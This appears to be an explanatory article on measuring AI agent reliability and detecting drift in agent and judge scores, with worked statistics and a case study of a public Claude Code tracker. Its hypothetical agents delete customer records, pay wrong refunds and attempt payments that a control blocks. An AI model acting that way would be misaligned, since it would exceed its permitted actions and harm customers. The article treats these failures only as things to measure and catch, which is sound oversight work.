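The overall reliability score is the plain average of three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

The equal weights were chosen rather than derived from evidence. An open review of the February preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objects that the right weights depend on the use, and that combining metrics that rise and fall together counts the same property twice. Part of the overlap comes from the Brier score, which already includes calibration and discrimination. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the metrics separate and requiring testers to set a minimum for acceptance before the runs begin.

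Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because averaging could hide rare, severe failures. If an agent's safety score falls from 0.99 to 0.95, its risk on their scale is five times as high. In an average of four dimensions, that drop would lower the total by only 0.01, and a small gain in calibration could cancel it.

They define risk as the frequency of violations times their average severity:

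risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

safety = 1 − risk

A judge model (GPT-4o in the study) rates each error's severity from 0 to 10. Software converts the rating into a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and only the worst violation in a task counts.

An agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting customer records, in 1% of tasks has a risk of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a safety score of 0.99. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 and the same safety score. At 2,000 tasks a day, the formula gives the same score to 20 deletions as to 80 low-severity violations.

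The arithmetic is sound if a deletion is four times as bad as a minor error. If it is a thousand times as bad, the first agent does 250 times as much expected harm as the second. The conversion compresses the scale further. The judge's instructions describe exposure of personal data as high severity, with a rating of 6 to 8, but the software counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the same product of frequency and severity, but adds that the severity of agents' failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. Weights with a maximum ratio of four to one can't represent such a distribution.

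Reporting the two parts separately does distinguish these agents. The one that deletes records has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm severity score of 0, compared with 0.96 and 0.75 for the other. But the harm severity score can mislead when plotted alone, because it covers only runs with violations. An agent with both problems, high-severity violations in 1% of tasks and low-severity ones in another 4%, would have a harm severity score of 0.6. If the shop fixes all the low-severity violations, the score drops to 0, although the agent has become safer.

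### What the study found

The current version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change, cancel or book flights, and grades the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

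Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five variations of each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate runs, software disrupted a fifth of tool calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed the data format, for example by renaming fields and rewriting 14:00 as 2 PM.

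Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The gain in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the 15 agents' scores on each metric, which show that the dimensions of reliability changed quite differently.

Outcome consistency was low throughout, and the newest models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

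Most models performed well despite faults and changed formats. Rewording affected them more, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different search.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, though the τ-bench plots still show severe overconfidence for all models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A team that wants to send doubtful runs to a human needs discrimination, so better calibration is of limited help.

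The newest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

### How much weight the results can bear

The high scores for fault robustness are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the tests ran as described, only about 2% of all tool calls returned a failure to the agent.

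Some of the sensitivity to wording that the rewording test measures may come from tasks that became easier or harder when reworded. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variation asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but the filtering described removes formatting debris and very short outputs, not changes in difficulty.

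The safety assessment uses 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs per model. If a model commits a severe violation in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 27% chance that no severe violation appears in 130 runs. Any mistakes by the judge also affect the severity ratings.

Faulty answer keys also distort the metrics. When the researchers narrowed the full set of 50 airline tasks to the 26 sound ones, predictability improved the most. An agent that solves a task and reports success looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong. The same would happen at the shop if its reference labels were wrong.

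The researchers acknowledge further limits. For each benchmark they used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might give different results. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, which may overstate the consistency of agents that run at higher temperatures. The tests cover ordinary variation, not deliberate attacks. An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

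### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. One view is therefore that developers should simply make agents more capable, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" below that. They say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, one agent may fail on the same few tasks in every run while another with the same score fails on different tasks from run to run.

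Outcome consistency becomes redundant with the pass rate as an agent's success rises, well before the agent is perfect. An agent with an average pass rate of A can't have an outcome consistency below (2A − 1)². At a pass rate of 80%, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so knowing the pass rate narrows it down very little. At 99%, it can't fall below 0.96.

The argument is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent with a 99% pass rate on familiar wording may still fail when the wording is unfamiliar. At 2,000 requests a day, that rate also leaves 20 failures, and it doesn't show which runs fail or how much damage they do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some evidence by applying the same framework to CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research on which accuracy had become too high to separate the agents. No agent's confidence distinguished its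 correct results from its incorrect ones better than chance. These estimates are imprecise because agents that rarely fail provide few failures to compare, but they give no sign that higher accuracy came with better discrimination.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it is acted on. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work. The shop's agent needs to be more reliable than that because it pays out money without anyone reviewing the payment first.

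### Recoverability and governability

The twelve metrics describe the agent's behaviour up to the end of a run. Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average times to detect and repair a failure, and how often a rollback works. *Governability* is whether an organisation can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time, and trace and delete data when it has to.

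Recoverability can matter more than a difference in failure rates between two agents. If the shop holds every refund for an hour and catches most of the wrong ones, an agent that makes twice as many errors may cost it less than a better agent whose payments go out at once. Much of this depends on the shop's systems rather than the model. Rabanser and colleagues left out availability and maintainability for that reason, treating them as properties of the infrastructure, but a shop that wants to know its risk has to count both. So far the two added dimensions are only a proposal. The case studies in Pan and colleagues' paper cover self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation, and none measures how well an agent's failures can be undone.

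*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for similar figures, such as successful recoveries and the time to reach a safe state, as well as a count of prohibited actions that the agent attempted but a control blocked. If the shop's payment system refuses refunds above $100, an attempt to refund $500 does no harm and may never lead to a customer complaint, but the shop would want to know if such attempts had doubled.

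Pan and colleagues also keep an older engineering definition, in which reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no fixed range of tasks and no stable set of conditions. They offer their metrics as a working substitute. The shop is in a better position than the field as a whole, since it can define a failed refund and count its requests. It could therefore state a rate, such as wrong payments per 10,000 requests. Pan and colleagues warn that failure counts without such a denominator aren't rates, and that the evidence may no longer apply whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

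### Which metrics a live chart can show

The shop can compute five of the twelve metrics from live runs. Compliance and harm severity need only the traces, a list of rules and a judge. The three predictability metrics need a verdict on whether each run succeeded and the agent's stated confidence, which the shop can get by asking one extra question at the end of the run. If the judge gives the verdict, these metrics measure how well the agent predicts the judge's verdict. The shop can also get blocked actions and repair times from live records.

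The other seven compare runs of the same task, and live traffic offers only rough substitutes. The spread of costs across all live runs mostly reflects the difference between simple and difficult requests. Comparing runs with and without tool faults is also misleading, because difficult requests involve more tool calls and so meet more faults. The effect of wording is hard to isolate because customers who word their requests differently also want different things.

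To measure these metrics, the shop needs its fixed test set and a copy of its systems, since repeating a real refund request would pay the customer twice. The study's design requires at least 12 runs per task, or 480 for 40 tasks: five normal runs, five with reworded requests, one with faults and one with changed formats. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automating such tests and triggering an alert when a metric changes by a statistically significant amount. If an update turned the steady agent into the erratic one, the shop's overall live pass rate would stay at 80%, but outcome consistency on the test set would fall from 1 to about 0.5.

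## How a real decline is told from chance

All of these scores also vary by chance. At the shop, where the daily standard error is 1.9 points, readings of 90% and 94% are ordinary for an agent with a true pass rate of 92%. The team needs a rule that detects a lasting decline soon enough to be useful, without raising false alarms every week.

### Noise, dips, steps and slopes

*Noise* is chance variation in which runs the shop scored and how the agent handled them. A *dip* has a real cause that goes away, such as an outage at the payment provider on Tuesday afternoon. A *step* is a sudden change that lasts, for example when an update lowers the true pass rate from 92% to 88% overnight. A *slope* is a lasting change that builds gradually, as when the help pages the agent searches go out of date. Only steps and slopes count as drift, because they last.

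On the first bad day, a step looks like a dip, and a small dip looks like noise. Only later scores can tell them apart, so some delay is unavoidable. The distinction also depends on how often someone reads the chart. A two-day fault is a step in hourly scores but a brief dip in a series that covers a year.

AWS advises teams to alert on threshold violations and persistent negative trends rather than single-point dips, because slow problems are the hardest to diagnose afterwards. This is sensible for finding drift, but a single dip can also do harm. If an outage leads a shop's agent to pay fifty customers twice, the shop wants to know the same day, so it needs a separate alarm, such as a count of duplicate payments.

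### False alarms against delay

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes an alarm as a *stopping time*, a rule that decides when to stop and act using only the scores that have arrived so far:

τ = the first time t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Z₁ to Zₜ are the scores up to time t, W is a statistic the team computes from them, and b is the threshold. If the agent changes at time κ, an alarm at time τ is false when it comes before κ, and otherwise has a delay of τ − κ. Lowering b shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The methods below use different statistics for W.

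With a fixed threshold, W depends only on today's score. The table shows how three thresholds would affect the shop, assuming 200 independent runs a day.

| Alarm if the day's pass rate is below | Average time between false alarms at a true rate of 92% | Average time to an alarm after a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 days | 1.3 days |
| 87% | 6 months | 3.5 days |
| 85% | 9 years | 12 days |

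The right threshold depends on how much harm a late alarm does and how much work a false alarm wastes. If the success rate falls from 92% to 88%, 80 more requests out of 2,000 fail each day. With the threshold at 85%, about 960 customers would be affected before the alarm, compared with about 280 at 87%. Avoiding those extra failures is surely worth one false alarm every six months, which wastes a morning of reading traces. At 90%, false alarms would waste a morning every eight days, and the team would probably soon stop reading the traces.

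Scoring more runs improves both columns at once, but small declines take many more runs to detect than large ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

### Why a 5% test does not stay at 5%

A team may prefer to let a significance test set the threshold. A rolling test takes the pass rate p̂ of the last n runs and compares it with a baseline p₀:

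z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If nothing has changed, z falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time. That rate applies to a single test planned in advance, but a monitoring system repeats the test. If it tests a fresh batch of runs every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Many teams instead re-run the test at every new score. False alarms then build up, because z can cross the line by chance at each new score. They build up more slowly than they would if the tests were independent, because consecutive tests share nearly all their runs and so tend to agree. When Li re-ran a 5% test at every new score, it gave a false alarm on 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. The problem was already known from A/B tests, in which a website compares two versions of a page. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential testing to the checking of agents'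 work, cites a 2017 paper on "peeking" at such tests.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm even when each test uses all the runs since launch instead of a rolling window. If the team tests ten times at equal intervals, using a two-sided 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, the chance approaches 100%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. For a daily test over a year, each test gets 0.05/365, and the alarm threshold moves from 1.64 standard errors below the baseline to 3.64. If the team follows ten categories of request instead of one total, the threshold moves to about 4.2. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%, but a real decline triggers the alarm later, and the team has to decide at the start how many tests it will run.

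### Methods that remember earlier scores

A fixed daily threshold ignores the difference between one score of 88% and five in a row. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries the past forward:

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is today's score and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's score counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16%, the day before's for 12.8%, and so on. In the long run, the standard error of the average is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single day's score. With λ = 0.2, that factor is one third, which gives a standard error of 0.64 points. The shop could set its alarm three standard errors below 92%, at about 90.1%.

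A single day at 84% would then lower the average to 90.4% without triggering an alarm. A lasting fall to 88% would lower it to 91.2%, then 90.6%, then just below 90.1%, so the alarm would come after about three days. A smaller λ gives older scores more weight, which helps detect small, lasting declines but delays the response to large ones.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ₀ − k − xₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

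μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the fall that the team wants to catch. Xie traces this family of methods to a paper by E. S. Page from 1954. With a baseline of 92 and an allowance of 2, the shop adds up how far each day falls below 90. Good days reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of good scores cannot build up credit that would hide a later decline.

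Suppose the scores on five days are 91%, 93%, 88%, 87% and 89%. The sum is then 0, 0, 2, 5 and 6. With h = 5, the alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no day fell below 87%. A single day at 84% would add 6 and also set off the alarm. If the shop raises h to 7, one such day no longer sets off the alarm, but a lasting fall to 88% takes about one more day to detect.

The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative that replaces the baseline with the running mean of all scores so far:

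mₜ = sum over i ≤ t of (x̄ᵢ − δ − xᵢ), with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) > h

x̄ᵢ is the mean of the first i scores, and δ is the allowance. Subtracting the lowest value reached so far does the same job as the zero in CUSUM. The team does not need to know the baseline beforehand, which is convenient for a new agent. The drawback is that a decline also lowers the running mean. If the score has been falling steadily since the start, the mean falls half as fast, so the measured gap is only half the real one.

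All these methods need an alarm threshold, and the right one depends on how scores vary while the agent is healthy. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classical detectors often set it by assuming that the scores before the change follow a known or simple distribution, which is impractical for the free-form inputs and outputs of generative AI. This is less of a problem for passes and fails from independent runs, which follow a very simple distribution. It matters more for grades from 1 to 5, or for runs that fail together. In those cases, the team would have to collect scores over a long healthy period and count how often each threshold gave a false alarm.

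The paper also objects that teams have to choose their metrics in advance. They can therefore miss any change that those metrics do not reflect, even with a better detector.

### Betting against a healthy agent

An *e-process* keeps false alarms under control without a healthy stretch for setting the threshold, and the team can check it after every run. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the agent is worse than its baseline. Say the baseline is a pass rate of 0.9. Each run has a score x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and multiplies the gambler's wealth by

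1 + (0.9 − x)

A pass multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a failure by 1.9. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $20. Five failures in a row at the start would trigger it, since 1.9⁵ is 24.8.

If the agent still passes 90% of its runs, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the game is fair. The wealth still usually shrinks. For example, nine passes and one failure multiply it by 0.9⁹ × 1.9, or about 0.74. The expected wealth stays at $1 because an unusually high number of failures occasionally makes the wealth grow large.

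Now suppose the pass rate drops to 0.7. Seven passes and three failures multiply the wealth by 0.9⁷ × 1.9³, or about 3.28. An average growth of about 12.6% per run turns $1 into $20 in about 25 runs, though the actual number varies by chance.

*Ville's inequality* gives the guarantee. If the wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no tendency to grow on average, then

chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

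With the alarm at 20, α is 5%. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth at the end is at most the starting $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, that outcome alone would contribute more than 5% × $20 = $1 to that expectation.

Unlike the repeated z-test, this method keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the team checks after every run indefinitely. Setting the alarm at 100 limits that chance to 1%, but detecting the fall to 0.7 then takes more runs, about 39. As Li notes, the scores only need a fixed minimum and maximum, so the method also works for grades from 1 to 5 once the team rescales them.

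The size of the bet affects how small a decline the method can detect. With the multiplier above, the wealth tends to grow only if the true pass rate falls below about 86%. If the rate falls to 88%, the wealth still tends to shrink, because the bets are too large for such a small advantage. Betting λ times as much changes the multiplier to 1 + λ(0.9 − x). For a fall to 88%, the best λ is about 0.22, and the alarm then takes about 1,400 runs, or a week at the shop's rate. Nobody knows the size of a decline in advance, so Li's version sets each bet from the results so far. The guarantee still holds as long as the bet on a run doesn't depend on that run's result.

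A long healthy period also delays the alarm. With λ = 1, the typical wealth after 100 healthy runs is about 5 cents. If the pass rate then fell to 0.7, the alarm would take about 51 runs instead of 25, and after 1,000 healthy runs it would take about 280. Bets that shrink towards zero while the agent does well reduce this loss of wealth. Methods called *e-detectors* start a new bet at every run. They give up the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm and instead guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, which is arguably more useful for an agent that will run for years.

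The guarantee also requires each run to have at least a 90% chance of passing, given everything that came before it. In real traffic, repeated requests from one customer can violate this condition, and four quick failures over the same missing order multiply the wealth by 13. The shop should therefore enter one average score per customer. The method does not identify the cause of a decline. A change in the mix of tasks can trigger a valid alarm even when the agent hasn't changed.

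### How a moving baseline hides a slow decline

A comparison of the last week with the preceding month can miss a slow decline, because the baseline is continually updated and falls along with the score. Suppose an agent's pass rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. The midpoint of the last seven days is 18.5 days later than the midpoint of the preceding 30, so the two averages differ by 1.85 points. They still differ by 1.85 points after 200 days, when the pass rate has gone from 92% to 72%. An alert for a 5-point drop would most likely not go off in that time.

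At 200 scored runs a day, 1.85 points is a little over two standard errors early in the decline. A plain 5% test would detect the decline on most days, but it would also raise so many false alarms that the team may stop trusting it. A test strict enough to repeat every day for a year would miss the decline on most days.

With a fixed baseline, the gap between the baseline and a declining pass rate grows. The shop's CUSUM, with a baseline of 92% and a threshold of 5, would start adding up shortfalls after 20 days, when the pass rate falls below 90%. Without random variation, the alarm would come after about 30 days, when the pass rate is 89%.

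However, a fixed baseline goes out of date. If an update raises the pass rate to 96%, a later fall back to 92% triggers no alarm. Xie also mentions work on groups of interacting agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or the inputs adapt to them. The team could reset the baseline with each release, but ten releases that each lose one point would lower the pass rate by ten points without an alarm. Before each reset, the team should compare the new version with the old one on the fixed test set. It should also keep a comparison with the version from a year ago.

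### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab runs a public tracker that tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day. On the tracker's page, MarginLab calls itself an independent third party and says it aims to detect statistically significant degradations (quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*). Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project.

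The tracker uses 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. In each task, the agent must change the code so that a set of failing tests pass, without breaking the tests that already passed (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Code grades the results, so a fall in the score can't come from a shift in a judge's standards.

In January 2026, the tracker showed a fall from 58% to 54% over a month and marked it as statistically significant. Several users on the forum Hacker News objected that 50 tasks a day were too few.

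Fifty runs, the total for one day, are too few to reliably tell a decline of a few points from chance. For an agent that succeeds on 58% of runs, the standard error of a day's score is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or about 7 points. Even after a real fall from 58% to 54%, a day from the later period would score higher than a day from the earlier one about a third of the time. Over 30 days, the tracker collects 1,500 runs, and the standard error shrinks to 1.3 points.

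The strength of the monthly evidence depends on the baseline. If the 58% were exact, a fall of 4 points would be about three standard errors. If it were estimated from another 1,500 runs, both figures would be uncertain, and the fall would be about 2.2 standard errors. That is still significant at the 5% level, but it is weaker evidence when a tracker checks for a fall every day.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker's thresholds for a significant change were later 13.8 points for the daily score (50 runs), 4.8 for the weekly score (350 runs) and 2.3 for the monthly score (1,400 runs). A 4-point fall would therefore be significant only in the monthly score.

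In the discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five times a day would be 1,500 runs, as many as the tracker collects in a month. The tracker's developer estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage prices, so 1,500 would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

### What repeating the same tasks changes

These standard errors are calculated as if every run had the same chance of passing, but the tracker repeats the same tasks, and an agent solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose it always solves 24 of the 50 tasks, never solves 16, and solves the other ten half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the results on those ten tasks vary from day to day. The daily standard error is then 3.2 points instead of 7, and the monthly one is 0.6 instead of 1.3, so a fall of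 4 points over a month is very unlikely to be chance.

Another objection from the thread was that the tracker should correct for the number of comparisons it makes. If the daily scores varied as widely as the simple formula implies, 30 daily tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 79% of months. But with the mix of tasks just described, a change of 13.8 points would be more than four standard errors, so false alarms would be very rare and the daily test would be stricter than it needs to be.

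The smaller standard error applies only to these 50 tasks. Suppose the whole fall came from two tasks that the agent used to solve every day and now never solves. The agent has certainly changed on those two. But if the 50 tasks are treated as a sample of coding work in general, the standard error of the change is about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 1.5. Only new tasks can narrow that interval. Results for each task would show whether a fall was spread across many tasks or came from a few.

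### Whether anyone confirmed a cause

A member of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness, the software around the model, on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The fault can explain little of the monthly fall. A three-day fault would have to lower the score by 40 points each day to lower a 30-day average by 4 points, and drops that large would have stood out even in the daily scores. The fall over the whole month therefore has no confirmed cause.

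Users in the thread suggested several causes, including changes to Claude Code's prompts and tools, bugs in the software that runs the model, and cost-cutting that reduces the model's quality. Anthropic denies that it lowers quality because of demand or server load. The tracker can't identify the cause, because it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and so measures the model and the software around it together. That combination is the right thing to measure for someone who pays for the product.

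The computer that runs the tests can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, under six limits on computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 2.1% with three times the resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The first drop, 3.7 points, is nearly as large as the fall in MarginLab's score. Nothing suggests that MarginLab's computers changed that month, but teams running such tests should log infrastructure errors separately.

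A steady score on the tracker would not have ruled out a fault either. Anthropic traced the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in its products and reported that its API, through which other programs call the model directly, was unaffected. A test that used only the API would therefore have missed all three. MarginLab runs its tasks in Claude Code itself, so it has a better chance of detecting such faults, but not all of them. Willison (2026) highlights one that began on 26 March. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark task that runs without an hour's pause would never trigger that bug.

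### When the test set is faulty

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Their effect on a trend in scores depends on how they are broken.

Suppose 15 of the 50 tasks reject every correct solution. The highest possible score is then 70%, and a measured fall from 58% to 54% corresponds to a fall from 83% to 77% on the other 35 tasks, or nearly 6 points. Because the agent fails the 15 faulty tasks every time, they make a decline look smaller but can't cause one.

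Tests with unstated requirements are more troublesome. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, the agent passes only when it happens to choose that name. A new prompt could change the names the agent chooses and turn passes into failures, even though users would notice no loss of quality. Two such tasks out of 50 would account for the entire 4 points. MarginLab selected its own subset, so its share of broken tasks may be well above or below 30%.

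Repairing the test set also disrupts the series of scores. If MarginLab removed 15 tasks that always fail, the score would jump from 58% to 83%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that benchmark publishers should disclose their audit results and the hidden requirements in their tests, and should add a second score on any cleaner subset. A tracker that has kept the result of every task can also recalculate its earlier scores on the sound tasks alone and plot both sets of scores.

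Sometimes a team has to replace the whole test set. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and, as Ganhotra recounts, retired it in February 2026. A team that changes test sets can run both for a month, so that a decline during the changeover still shows on at least one of them.

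## Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

Every method in the last section relies on the judge's scores, so an alarm shows that the scores have fallen but not why. The agent may have got worse, but the supplier may also have updated the judge, or a colleague may have edited its prompt. Take the earlier judge, which passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and an agent with a true pass rate of 90%. The chart shows 88.5%. If an updated judge passes only 90% of good outputs and still passes 30% of bad ones, the chart drops to 84%. It would also drop to 84% if the judge stayed the same and the agent's true pass rate fell to 83%. The shop therefore can't tell from the chart alone whether to repair the judge or the agent.

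### Four causes of a falling score

Besides a worse agent or a changed judge, a score can fall for two other reasons. Incoming tasks can get harder, as they did after the holiday, or the standard for good work can change. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. The agent looks up the new policy and refuses a refund on a 45-day-old order. A judge still using the old rubric marks this correct refusal as a failure, which lowers the score.

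All four causes can change the live score, so the shop needs other measurements to tell them apart. It can store some old outputs, have the current judge rescore them, and ask people to relabel them.

| What changed | Live score | Judge's new scores for stored outputs | People's new labels for stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Changes | Same | Same |
| Incoming tasks | Changes | Same | Same |
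| Judge | Changes | Change | Same |
| Standard of quality | May change | Same until someone edits the rubric | Change |

The shop can't tell from stored outputs whether the agent got worse or the tasks got harder. For that, it needs its fixed test set or separate scores for each category of request. Changes in the agent and the judge can also cancel out. If the agent gets worse in the same week that the judge becomes more lenient, the score may stay flat and no alarm goes off.

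### Comparing a judge with its own past

A cheaper idea is to check whether the distribution of a judge's live scores has changed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a platform for running teams of agents that does this. It stores the distribution of each judge's early scores, P₀, and compares it with the current distribution, Pₜ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ D(Pₜ ‖ M), where M = (P₀ + Pₜ)/2

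D(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all possible scores. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no score in common. The platform suspends a judge from voting when its divergence exceeds 0.877. If at least half the judges cross this threshold at once, the platform resets their reference distributions using a held-out evaluation set.

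With this threshold, an alarm would almost never go off. Bhardwaj doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms the maximum divergence is 0.693, so the alarm could never go off. With base 2, the maximum is 1, and the shop's fall from 92% to 88% gives a divergence of about 0.003. Even if the judge went from passing 92% of runs to failing all of them, the divergence would be only 0.79. On a scale with more grades, the divergence can exceed the threshold of 0.877 only if the old and new distributions overlap by less than about 12%, for example because nearly all grades used to be 4 or 5 and are now 1 or 2.

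Bhardwaj attributes the threshold, Θ, to *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules while an agent runs. In that paper, Θ is an index of the agent's reliability, and higher values are better. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines it as a weighted sum of compliance, stability, infrequency of violations and resilience under stress. In the first paper's tests with 12-turn conversations, four models averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 on this index. The highest drift score, which combines rule violations with a Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.264. A value of 0.877 would be normal for the index but extremely high for a divergence, which suggests that someone confused the two.

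Live scores depend on the agent's outputs as well as on the judge, so a lower threshold would not solve the problem. If an update makes the agent worse, a good judge gives lower grades, and the platform may suspend that judge even though its grades are correct. If several good judges lower their grades together, the platform recalibrates them, although their agreement is evidence that the agent has changed. When only one judge's scores move, that judge is the more likely cause, unless it is the only one that can recognise a new kind of fault.

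The held-out set is the most useful part of the design because rescoring the same outputs rules out a change in the agent as the cause of a change in scores. However, the platform uses the set only after at least half the judges have crossed the threshold. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that if a judge behaved oddly during the initial period, the reference would be biased and could hide later drift.

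### Li's anchor set

Li has the judge re-score fixed outputs from the start. An *anchor set* is a collection of fixed outputs with frozen human labels that the current judge keeps re-scoring. The method has five steps:

1. People label each anchor on every criterion, and the team converts the labels to a scale from 0 to 1. It uses these outputs for nothing else.
2. The judge scores all the anchors once. The average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline, so a judge that was always slightly harsh does not set off an alarm.
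3. At every fifth item in the live stream, the software picks an anchor at random and sends it to the current judge.
4. The software converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1: g = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2. If the judge gives 0.70 and the human label is 0.75, g is 0.475.
5. Two e-processes for each criterion, the betting method from the last section, bet that the gap has moved away from its baseline, g₀.

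One bets that the judge has become harsher, and the other that it has become more lenient:

harsher: multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

more lenient: multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(g − g₀)

With five criteria there are ten such bets. Li allows a 10% chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm. Split evenly, that is 1% per bet, so each bet raises an alarm when its balance reaches $100.

A separate main monitor tracks the live outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, the main judge scores a random 30%, and prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores. The monitor runs a separate e-process for each combination of criterion and topic, because pooling topics can hide a decline in one of them. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected it.

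The two monitors together lead to one of three verdicts:

- **No change:** neither alarm goes off.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, without it, or no more than W items after it.
- **Agent:** the main alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items.

W is the *guard window*, the time the team waits before blaming the agent. At the shop's 2,000 requests a day, a window of 300 items would last less than four hours.

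### Why the anchor alarm must come in time

A decline in the agent can't change the anchor scores, because the agent produced the anchor outputs before monitoring began and their labels are frozen. Only the judge can differ between one scoring and the next. If the agent alone gets worse, the rule attributes the drop to the judge only when the anchor monitor raises a false alarm, which has at most a 10% chance of happening, however long the monitoring lasts.

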